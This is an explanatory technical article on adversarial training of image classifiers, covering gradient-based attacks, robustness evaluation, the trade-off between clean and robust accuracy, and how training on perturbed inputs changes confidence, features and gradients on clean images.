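# Does adversarial training change how a model behaves on clean, unperturbed inputs?

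## Adversarial training and what can be measured on clean inputs

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. Unlike standard training, which uses the dataset as it is, adversarial training alters each input slightly, in whatever way most increases the network's error, and trains the network on the altered version. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, and most of what they know about its side effects comes from those models. The method is meant to improve behaviour on altered inputs, but it also affects behaviour on clean inputs, which are dataset inputs that nobody has altered to fool the model.

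### Attacks and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that the network misclassifies even though it is very close to one the network classifies correctly. Closeness is defined by a norm, which measures the size of the change, and a perturbation budget ε, which sets the largest size allowed. A budget in the L∞ norm limits the change to each pixel value, while a budget in the L2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones, uses the customary budgets of 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for the small images of CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for the larger photographs of ImageNet. A digital image usually stores 256 brightness levels per colour channel, so a budget of 4/255 allows each value to change by at most four levels.

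Changes this small can cause errors because there are so many of them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this with a linear model. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average absolute value m. Shifting every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so shifts too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

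The same reasoning gave them a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss, y the correct label, and ∇ₓL the loss gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, with one number per pixel and channel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient each time, and pulls the result back inside the budget whenever it strays out (the projection Π):

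xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Attacks on standard networks are much stronger when they take many gradient steps instead of one. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked a standard ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Single-step FGSM reduced its accuracy to 38.0%, while twenty steps of PGD reduced it to 0.2%.

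Both percentages are robust accuracies, meaning the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Any such figure is an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them using a loss that ignores the overall scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, also uses gradients but searches for the smallest change that flips the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the model up to 5,000 times. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy was over 10% below the reported figure for 13 of them. AutoAttack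 has since become the usual test, but it cannot prove that a model is robust to other attacks.

### The two training objectives

Standard training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss on clean inputs:

min over θ of E[ L(x, y; θ) ]

Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, puts a maximisation inside:

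min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates the solution. For each batch of images, the algorithm runs a few PGD steps against the current weights, replaces the originals with the perturbed images, and updates the weights as usual. With three PGD steps, a batch takes eight passes through the network instead of the two that standard training takes. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured close to four times the running time of standard training.

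The clean input appears in the second objective only as the centre of the allowed region. Since δ = 0 is always allowed, the worst-case loss can never be lower than the clean loss, so reducing the worst-case loss also lowers the upper bound on the clean loss. But the optimiser will trade a somewhat higher clean loss for a larger reduction in loss at the worst nearby point. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a milder objective that gave equal weight to the clean loss and the FGSM loss.

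### Measuring a network at a clean input

Accuracy on clean inputs is easy to define. Sensitivity takes more care, because researchers measure it in several ways that do not always agree. A toy model small enough to work by hand shows how the measures fit together. Take an "image" of two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.3), with values between 0 and 1, and a classifier with two classes:

score A = 3·x₁  
score B = 2 − 4·x₂

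The scores, or logits, are 1.8 for class A and 0.8 for the other class, so the model predicts A by a margin of 1. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. If A is the correct label, the usual cross-entropy loss is −log(0.731) = 0.313.

A logit gradient is the derivative of one score with respect to the input. In the toy model, it is (3, 0) for A and (0, −4) for B. Stacking the two as rows gives the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all scores with respect to all pixels. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches input changes along a set of perpendicular directions. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) explain in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that the largest singular value is the most that the scores can amplify a small input change. Here the singular values are 4, along the second pixel, and 3, along the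 first. But the predicted class depends on the gap between the scores, which changes fastest in the direction (3, 4), at a rate of 5, compared with 4 for a step of the same length along the second pixel.

The loss gradient blends the logit gradients, with the probabilities as weights:

∇ₓL = (0.731 − 1)·(3, 0) + 0.269·(0, −4) ≈ (−0.81, −1.08)

The gradient norm reduces this to a single number, either the sum of the absolute values (the L1 norm, 1.88) or the Euclidean length (the L2 norm, 1.34). Which norm is more relevant depends on the attacker's budget. An L∞ attacker may move every pixel by the full ε, so every entry of the gradient contributes its absolute value, and the loss rises by roughly ε times the L1 norm. For an L2 attacker, the relevant norm is L2. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives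 both pairings, which also suggest why training on perturbed inputs acts much like a penalty on the gradient norm. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report the L1 norm, whereas *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) defines its average gradient norm with L2, so the two sets of numbers are not interchangeable.

With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves the toy image to (0.5, 0.2), where A still has the higher score, 1.5 to 1.2. Based on the L1 norm of the gradient, the loss should rise by 0.188, but it rises by 0.241. Most of the difference comes from curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves. Curvature is measured by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Here they are about 4.9 and 0, and including them raises the prediction to 0.236.

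All the curvature in this example comes from the softmax and the loss, since the scores are straight lines. The scores of any network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, also have exactly zero curvature at almost any point, even if they bend sharply nearby. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore compare the gradient at the clean input with the gradient a small but finite distance h away, and divide the difference by h. The result depends on h and, strictly speaking, describes a neighbourhood of the clean input rather than that point alone.

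The last measure estimates how far the input is from being misclassified. The linearised distance treats the scores as straight lines and asks how far one must travel before a rival class catches up:

distance(x) = min over rivals j of (sᵢ(x) − sⱼ(x)) / ‖∇sᵢ(x) − ∇sⱼ(x)‖

where s stands for the scores and i is the predicted class. In the toy model this is 1 / ‖(3, 4)‖ = 1/5 = 0.2 in L2. For an L∞ attacker the denominator is the L1 norm, 7, and the distance is 0.143. That fits what FGSM does: a budget of 0.1 fails, while a budget of 0.15 brings the scores to 1.35 and 1.40 and flips the decision.

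The attack in *DeepFool* (2015) already relied on this geometry, re-linearising the model at each step until the predicted class changed. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula for many classes under the name "linearized robustness". The formula is exact only if the scores stay linear all the way to the decision boundary. In real networks they usually do not, but on ImageNet the estimate was reasonably close to the distances that actual attacks found.

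### Why units matter

A gradient norm is measured in loss per unit of pixel value, and papers scale pixel values differently. Some store pixels from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255. Many also normalise their inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation σ. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues use σ = 0.225 for ImageNet and divide ε by σ in their training formula to compensate. The table applies these conventions to the toy model. Its last row leaves the pixels unchanged and multiplies both scores by ten.

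| Version of the toy model | L1 norm of loss gradient | Budget equivalent to 0.1 | Linearised distance (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels from 0 to 1 | 1.88 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Pixels from 0 to 255 | 0.0074 | 25.5 | 51 |
| Pixels divided by σ = 0.225 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Scores multiplied by 10 | 0.0032 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

All four versions make the same decision on every image. In the first three, the norm times the budget is 0.188, so the conversion is harmless as long as the author states the scale. The fourth is more troubling because the model has become nearly certain of its answer and the loss gradient has almost vanished, yet exactly the same perturbations fool it. The linearised distance does not change, because the score gap and the score gradients grow in proportion.

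Resolution also affects the size of the gradient, and no simple conversion corrects for it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds no information, and trained a separate network at each size. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but the gradient's L1 norm grew roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, or about eightfold across that range. Strong adversarial training dampened this growth. Comparing a raw norm from CIFAR-10 with one from ImageNet is therefore not very informative. The safe comparison is between two models that share a dataset, a resolution and a preprocessing pipeline. Etmann and colleagues point out that preprocessing affects the gradient's direction too, since how closely it aligns with the image changes with colour space and normalisation.

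### Three questions

Asking whether adversarial training changes clean behaviour runs together three questions that need different evidence.

Adversarially trained models differ from standard models on clean inputs, and not only in accuracy. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with a range of perturbation budgets. Models trained with a small budget matched standard training in clean accuracy but had a much lower gradient norm, with more of the gradient's entries close to zero. Larger budgets also reduced clean accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when training data are scarce but reduces it when they are plentiful.

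The size of adversarial training's effect on gradient norms seems to depend on the architecture, but its direction looks stable. On clean ImageNet images, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found an average L1 gradient norm about 53 times smaller in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in a standard one. The ratio was about 104 for Swin-B, a vision transformer, and 71 for Swin-L, a larger version. These were public models with different training recipes, so the differences in ratio can't be attributed to architecture alone.

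The hardest question is whether someone who sees only clean behaviour can infer that a model is robust. It seems they partly can. Across CIFAR-10 networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained in several different ways, the average gradient norm predicted vulnerability almost perfectly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer on clean images only, with a penalty on the gradient norm, and it reached 51.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training. So small clean gradients can be part of what makes a model robust, not just a by-product of how it was trained. But a model can also have small gradients for reasons that don't make it robust, as the last row of the table shows, and under gradient masking the gradients are useless to an attacker even though nearby inputs still fool the model. Clean gradients can therefore support a claim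 that a model is robust, but testing the claim requires attacking the model.

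## Changes in clean predictions: accuracy, confidence and the features used

The best-known effect of adversarial training on clean inputs is a loss of accuracy. A common explanation is that some of the information that makes a classifier accurate also makes it easy to fool, so a robust classifier cannot rely on it. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this happens on an artificial dataset they constructed.

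### A dataset in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numerical features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise  
x₂, …, x_(d+1) ~ N(ηy, 1), independently of each other

In the running example, p is 0.95, so the first feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Each of the other features is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted towards the label by a small amount η.

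Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak features and η is 0.04. The sign of any one of them matches the label 51.6% of the time. The average of all 10,000 is also shifted towards the label by 0.04, but its standard deviation is only 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for x₁. Standard training optimizes only for accuracy, so it produces a classifier that relies on the weak features.

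An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η, or 0.08, can shift every weak feature by 0.08 towards the wrong label. Each weak feature then has a mean of 0.04 in the wrong direction, exactly as if it came from the other class, and the averaging classifier is almost always wrong. The same budget cannot flip the sign of x₁, which would take a shift of 1, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

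Adversarial training finds this second classifier because putting weight on a weak feature reduces the average margin under attack. For a linear classifier with weights w, the worst perturbation reduces the margin y·(w·x) by ε times the L1 norm of w. One unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.04 to the average margin, but the attacker subtracts 0.08. One unit on x₁ adds 0.9, and the attacker again subtracts 0.08. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier, puts no weight on the weak features when it minimises the adversarial loss. Its clean and robust accuracy are then both 95%. When it minimises the ordinary loss, its clean accuracy exceeds 99% and its robust accuracy is below 1%.

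Their main theorem covers every possible classifier, linear or not. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then for any L∞ budget of 2η or more:

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The reason is how a classifier handles conflicts, where x₁ and the weak features point to different labels. On clean inputs, conflicts occur 5% of the time, and the classifier should follow the weak features. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of all inputs, so it can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of these conflicts. The attacker reverses the weak features on every input, which creates a conflict in 95% of cases, and the classifier should now follow x₁. But these conflicts look exactly like the clean ones, so it still follows x₁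 in at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all inputs. In the remaining 5% of cases, both x₁ and the weak features point to the wrong label.

More training data would not help, since the theorem holds even when the distribution is fully known. The theorem does not show whether real photographs resemble this dataset. People recognise objects accurately and tiny perturbations do not fool them, which suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. Even if such a classifier exists, some of current models' accuracy may still come from brittle features.

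Linear classifiers trained on a simple real task, telling handwritten 5s from 7s, showed a similar pattern. Standard training put weight even on pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels below a certain correlation and reduced the L1 norm of the weights from 41.08 to 13.69. Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a classifier even more robust than the adversarially trained one, so the choice of features mattered more than the training method, at least in this small case.

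### How much accuracy is lost

When training data are scarce, adversarial training can raise clean accuracy instead of lowering it, because the perturbed images act as extra data and help the network learn which variations to ignore. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and less clearly on CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet. Even on the full MNIST dataset, adversarial training with a small L2 budget of 0.5 gave slightly higher clean accuracy than standard training (99.41% versus 99.31%).

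On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy at every perturbation budget tested. The standard network reached 92.20%. The table shows the clean accuracy of networks trained only on perturbed images and of networks trained on batches that were half clean.

| L∞ budget | Clean accuracy, perturbed only | Clean accuracy, half clean | Robust accuracy, perturbed only | Robust accuracy, half clean |
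|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 90.13% | 69.92% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 88.27% | 57.79% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 84.72% | 41.93% | 37.56% |

Adding clean images to training recovered some of the lost clean accuracy, but at a perturbation limit of 8/255, the gain of 5.2 points came with a loss of 4.4 points in robust accuracy. The absence of clean images from training therefore explains only part of the loss in clean accuracy.

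Newer models have much higher clean and robust accuracy. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks robust models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack where someone has found one. Its CIFAR-10 leader, a convolutional network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is only about one point below the 94.78% of the leaderboard's standard model. That gap probably understates the effect of robust training, because the leader is a far larger network and its training included 300 million synthetic images. The most robust network with the same architecture as the standard model, a WideResNet-28-10, has 92.16% clean accuracy, 2.6 points below the standard model, even with 20 million synthetic images.

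Clean accuracy tends to fall more on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the top model on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. The following averages from *VanillaBench* compare robust models with standard ones in two ways.

| Dataset and budget | All robust models with an exact match, against the same architecture | Ten most robust models, against the best standard model |
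|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | −4.0 points | −5.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | −7.9 points | −5.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | −14.0 points | −21.2 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | −8.5 points | −13.1 points |

The same-architecture column is the better guide to the effect of adversarial training itself, though differences in training data and recipes remain. It is also incomplete, because *VanillaBench* has exact matches for all 30 ImageNet models but only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 models. Individual results vary widely around the average. One ImageNet model was 0.4 points more accurate than its standard counterpart, while another was 20.5 points less accurate.

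Some of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. Several entries on the leaderboards combine a standard network with an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-100, one of these reaches 85.21% clean accuracy, ten points above the leader, with robust accuracy only four points lower. So the best single networks are still some way from the best trade-off between clean and robust accuracy possible with the data.

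All these figures are for image classifiers. For a language model, a clean input would be an ordinary, harmless prompt, and the side effects to look for would be refusals of harmless requests and a loss of general ability, which accuracy on CIFAR or ImageNet does not predict.

### Logits and confidence

Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, but adversarial training also changes the scores themselves. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango et al., 2021) compared standard and adversarially trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the adversarially trained models, the highest logit was much lower on average, and the gap between it and the second-highest was smaller. That gap was close to zero for many images and rarely exceeded five.

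A network with smaller gaps can still be harder to fool if its score gradients have shrunk by more than the gaps have, because the linearised distance is the gap divided by the size of those gradients. Within a single adversarially trained network, however, Seguin and colleagues found that images with large gaps were much more likely to survive an attack. In the standard networks, robust accuracy was zero, so even a large gap gave no protection.

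Low logits alone don't make a network robust. Researchers have tried to produce them directly by penalising large logits or by label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly softened labels. Seguin and colleagues recount that models trained in these ways, without perturbed inputs, resisted only a few kinds of attack.

Besides lowering confidence overall, adversarial training changes which images a network is most confident about. Seguin and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images within each class by the network's confidence. Between a standard and an adversarially trained network, 11.8% of images moved by more than half the length of the ranking, compared with about 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks with different random seeds. The adversarially trained networks were most confident about objects on plain backgrounds, whereas the images that standard networks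 classified most confidently were more varied.

Adversarially trained networks also ranked the other possible classes in much the same order as one another, but in a different order from standard networks. This similarity depended on the particular image. When Seguin and colleagues compared scores for different images of the same class, such as two frogs, the adversarially trained networks' scores matched less closely than the standard networks' did. Adversarially trained networks' scores for the wrong classes seem to contain more detail about the individual image.

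These comparisons are weakened by the large difference in accuracy between the CIFAR-10 networks, which was 94.5% for standard training and 74.0% for adversarial training. A network that is wrong more often should be less confident, and some of the reshuffling could come from its errors. But the logits on clean images carry information about robustness, because a second network that learns to copy them from an adversarially trained network gains some of its robustness. Seguin and colleagues found that even slight changes to the copied logits could weaken or remove this effect.

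Robust models are often less confident than standard ones. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 robust models from RobustBench with standard networks of the same architectures. They measured overconfidence as a model's average confidence in its wrong predictions. On clean CIFAR images, the standard networks were highly confident whether right or wrong, while the robust models were less confident in both cases. Some of the robust models, but none of the standard ones, had extra training data, which may account for part of the difference.

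Grabinski and colleagues found that robust models were consistently less overconfident than standard ones but not always better calibrated on clean data. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct, so calibration can be poor because confidence is too low as well as too high. On clean CIFAR images, the robust models' confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions about as well as the standard networks' confidence did. On clean ImageNet images, the standard network's confidence separated them best.

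Architecture also affects confidence. Two of the robust CIFAR-10 models had unusually low confidence, and so did the standard networks with the same designs. One design normalises its features and weights, and the other averages three networks. Confidence can change a great deal for reasons that have little to do with robustness, as it did when the toy model's scores were multiplied by ten.

### Texture and shape

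If adversarially trained networks do without some brittle features, they should fail on different images from standard networks. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this by damaging either the texture or the shape of objects in test images. They trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256 (photographs in 257 categories). For each dataset, they trained nine models adversarially with different attacks and budgets, one model normally, and one that they deliberately underfitted on clean images. The underfitted model had about the same clean accuracy as some of the adversarially trained ones, so it shows how much of a difference comes from lower accuracy alone.

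Zhang and Zhu removed texture from the test images by repainting each one in the style of a random painting, or by pushing every colour value almost to its minimum or maximum, which leaves little more than outlines. They broke up shapes by cutting each image into a grid of patches and shuffling them. None of the models saw a damaged image during training. They counted only the images that a model had classified correctly before the damage. The table gives the results on Caltech-256, with ordinary accuracy in its first row.

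| Caltech-256 test images | Standard | Underfitted | Adversarially trained, L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.3% | 69.0% | 66.4% |
| Repainted in another style | 16.8% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| Colour values pushed to extremes | 20.0% | 23.1% | 51.9% |
| Patches shuffled, 2×2 grid | 84.8% | 75.6% | 58.1% |
| Patches shuffled, 4×4 grid | 51.5% | 33.4% | 20.1% |

Adversarially trained networks did better than standard ones on images that had lost texture, and worse on images with broken shapes. The evidence is stronger in some tests than in others. The difference is large on images with extreme colours, and the underfitted model shows that lower accuracy doesn't explain it. The advantage on repainted images is only three points, though it is larger on Tiny ImageNet (18.8% against 7.3%). In the 4×4 shuffle, the underfitted model also did much worse than the standard one, so more than half of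 the drop may come from lower accuracy rather than greater reliance on shape.

The features a model uses can change without a large loss of clean accuracy. On Caltech-256, the model trained with a budget of only 1/255 had a clean accuracy of 79.1% and classified 22.1% of the repainted images correctly, more than the model trained with a budget of 8/255. Larger budgets did help on images with extreme colours, where accuracy rose from 34.8% at 1/255 to 51.9% at 8/255.

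Adversarially trained networks may be relying on coarse structure, which includes the outlines of objects, without necessarily recognising their shape. Zhang and Zhu also filtered the Caltech-256 images by spatial frequency. With only low frequencies left, which carry the broad areas of light and dark, an adversarially trained network classified 71.1% of the images correctly and the standard network 15.8%. With only high frequencies left, which carry fine detail, the figures were 3.6% and 16.5%. Removing frequencies at random left the two networks almost equally accurate, at 73.4% and 73.5%. The adversarially trained network therefore depended on coarse structure and was not more tolerant of damage in general.

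Relying on shape seems similar to human vision, and Tsipras and colleagues argued that robust models align better with human perception. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this on four robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two classifiers placed in different categories, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with 1,008 pictures in all.

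Reznik and colleagues tested four robust classifiers on pictures designed to make them disagree with one another. Each classifier matched a person's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other people matched it at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' scores understate their agreement with people, because two classifiers that always disagree must average 50% between them. The scores do show that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others. Seventeen other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This suggests that robust models share some human categories, but far from all of them. The gap could be much smaller on ordinary photographs, which aren't chosen to provoke disagreement.

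### Separate normalisation for clean and perturbed images

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) report an ImageNet experiment that complicates one possible explanation for all of these changes, that adversarial training simply leaves a network with features less useful for clean images. They studied batch normalisation, a layer found in most convolutional networks. During training, it subtracts each channel's average over the current batch and divides by the standard deviation. At test time, it uses running averages collected during training. If a batch contains both clean and perturbed images, these statistics describe a mixture of the two.

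Xie and Yuille trained a ResNet-152 with an L∞ budget of 16/255 and tested it with 2,000 PGD steps towards a randomly chosen wrong class. Forcing a specific wrong class is harder than causing any error, so the results are not comparable with AutoAttack figures. Robust accuracy was 20.9% when each training batch had equal numbers of clean and perturbed images. Training on only the perturbed images raised it to 39.2%.

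They then trained on both kinds of image again but gave the network two sets of batch-normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for perturbed images. Both kinds of image shared the same convolutional filters, which extract most of the features. With the clean layers, the network reached 79.3% clean accuracy, slightly above the 78.9% of a network trained only on clean images. With the perturbed layers, it reached 38.3% robust accuracy, almost as high as that of a network trained only on perturbed images.

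In this network, the same filters supported normal clean accuracy or strong robustness, depending on how the network rescaled their outputs, so learning from perturbed images had not made the filters less useful for clean ones. The averages and variances in the normalisation layers were also clearly larger for perturbed images. Shared normalisation may be part of the reason why the models trained by Tsipras and colleagues still lost accuracy when half of each batch was clean.

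The training objective also affects clean accuracy, though less. When Xie and Yuille added a term that pushed the logits of each clean image and its perturbed version closer together, clean accuracy with the clean layers fell from 0.4 points above standard training to half a point below it.

These results do not remove the trade-off in deployment. Xie and Yuille measured clean accuracy with one set of layers and robust accuracy with the other, but a deployed model has no way to determine whether an incoming image is clean or perturbed, so it cannot select the right set.

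## Why training on perturbed inputs changes the response at clean ones

Adversarial training computes the loss at perturbed inputs, but it also changes how strongly a network responds to small changes around clean ones. This is because each perturbation starts from a clean input, and how much it can increase the loss depends on how steeply the loss rises from that input. This relationship is exact for a linear classifier and approximate for a deep network.

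### Logistic regression, where the worst case is exact

Logistic regression computes a score w·x + b from a list of weights w and a constant b. With labels y of +1 or −1, its loss is

L = log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y·(w·x + b)

The margin m is positive when the prediction is correct. As with the linear classifiers that Tsipras and colleagues studied, the worst L∞ attack lowers it by ε times the L1 norm of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues could therefore replace the inner maximisation with a formula:

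worst-case L = log(1 + e^(−m + ε‖w‖₁))

FGSM finds this worst case in a single step, and no other attack within the budget can do better.

A model with one weight of 1 and 400 weights of 0.05 has an L1 norm of 1 + 400 × 0.05 = 21, so an attack with ε = 0.1 moves its score by 2.1. Without the small weights, the same attack moves the score by 0.1. The table compares the two versions, both with b = 0, on an input with label +1 whose first value is 1 and whose other 400 values are 0.05.

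| | All 401 weights | Large weight only |
|---|---|---|
| Clean margin | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Clean loss | 0.127 | 0.313 |
| Margin under attack | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Loss under attack | 0.744 | 0.341 |
| L1 norm of the clean loss gradient | 2.50 | 0.27 |

Standard training would keep the small weights because they carry real information and cut the clean loss by more than half. Adversarial training would drop them because they add 1 to the margin but let the attacker subtract 2. Dropping them also changes the model at clean inputs, since the gradient of the score is w at every input. The gradient of the clean loss shrinks about ninefold, even though the model has become less confident.

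This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds the L1 norm of the weights to the loss, except that here the norm is inside the logarithm, so it adds little to the loss when the margin is large. Reducing a margin of 10 by 2.1, for example, raises the loss by only 0.0003. Weight decay adds the full penalty whatever the margin. Goodfellow and colleagues observed the difference on MNIST, where a network trained well on attacks with ε = 0.25, but L1 weight decay on its first layer with a coefficient of just 0.0025 left it stuck at over 5% training error.

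A model can't avoid the penalty by scaling up all its weights to get larger margins, because this increases the attacker's effect in the same proportion. The relative sizes of the weights therefore still matter. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) proved that when a linear classifier can separate the data even after the worst allowed perturbation, gradient descent on the adversarial loss turns the weights towards the direction with the largest worst-case margin, whereas standard training favours the largest clean margin.

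One example dataset has two inputs, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), with the same label and a perturbation budget of 0.25. Standard training approaches weights in the ratio 2:1. Adversarial training drives the second weight towards zero relative to the first, because the attacker can reduce the first input's second coordinate from 0.25 to zero. It converges very slowly, with the distance from the final direction shrinking like ln(ln t)/ln t, which is still about 0.19 after a million steps.

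### The dual norm and the first-order penalty

The L1 norm appears in these formulas because the attacker's budget is in L∞. Other budgets lead to other norms. In general, the most that a perturbation of size 1 can gain against a gradient g is the dual norm of g:

‖g‖* = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 of g·δ

An L2 attacker does best by moving straight along the gradient g. To first order, this raises the loss by the Euclidean length of g per unit of budget, so the L2 norm is its own dual. An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker does best by changing only the pixel whose gradient entry is largest in absolute value. The dual norm is that absolute value, which is 1.08 for the two-pixel toy model, whose loss gradient was (−0.81, −1.08).

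The norm that limits the attack affects which weights remain nonzero after training. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) derives the exact worst-case squared error, (|r| + ε‖w‖*)², where r is the clean error, ε is the maximum size of the perturbation and ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights. On data from 442 diabetes patients, training against L∞ attacks set some weights to exactly zero and gave almost the same solutions as the lasso, a standard method for selecting variables. Training against L2 attacks gave results close to ridge regression, which shrinks weights without usually removing them.

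The effect also depends on the size of the perturbation budget. When a linear model has more weights than training examples, many settings of the weights can fit the clean data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that, below a certain budget, adversarial training finds the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. With a large enough budget, it sets every weight to zero. So a small budget can change a model's sensitivity without reducing its accuracy on the clean training data.

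Adding a penalty to adversarial training can still help when data is limited. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) analysed adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data and found that explicitly penalising the dual norm could improve both clean and robust accuracy compared with other penalties. The choice of penalty mattered more as the perturbations grew.

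A deep network has no single weight vector that describes its response everywhere, but the loss gradient plays the same role near a given input. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues start from the first-order approximation

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL(x)·δ

and choose the worst δ within the budget, which gives

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖*

If half of the training loss comes from the clean input and half from the attacked one, as in the objective of Goodfellow and colleagues, the average is

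½·L(x) + ½·(L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖*) = L(x) + (ε/2)·‖∇ₓL(x)‖*

Training on this mixture thus approximates standard training with an added penalty of ε/2 times the dual norm of the loss gradient at the clean input. Training on attacked inputs alone doubles the coefficient to ε. This happens without computing the gradient norm, because the attack raises the loss more where the slope at the clean input is steeper, and the weight updates then reduce that loss.

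Random perturbations do not have this effect, because their first-order contributions average to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST images with random noise of up to ε added to each pixel. FGSM still fooled these networks on 86.2% or 90.4% of test images, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on FGSM images reduced this rate to 17.9%.

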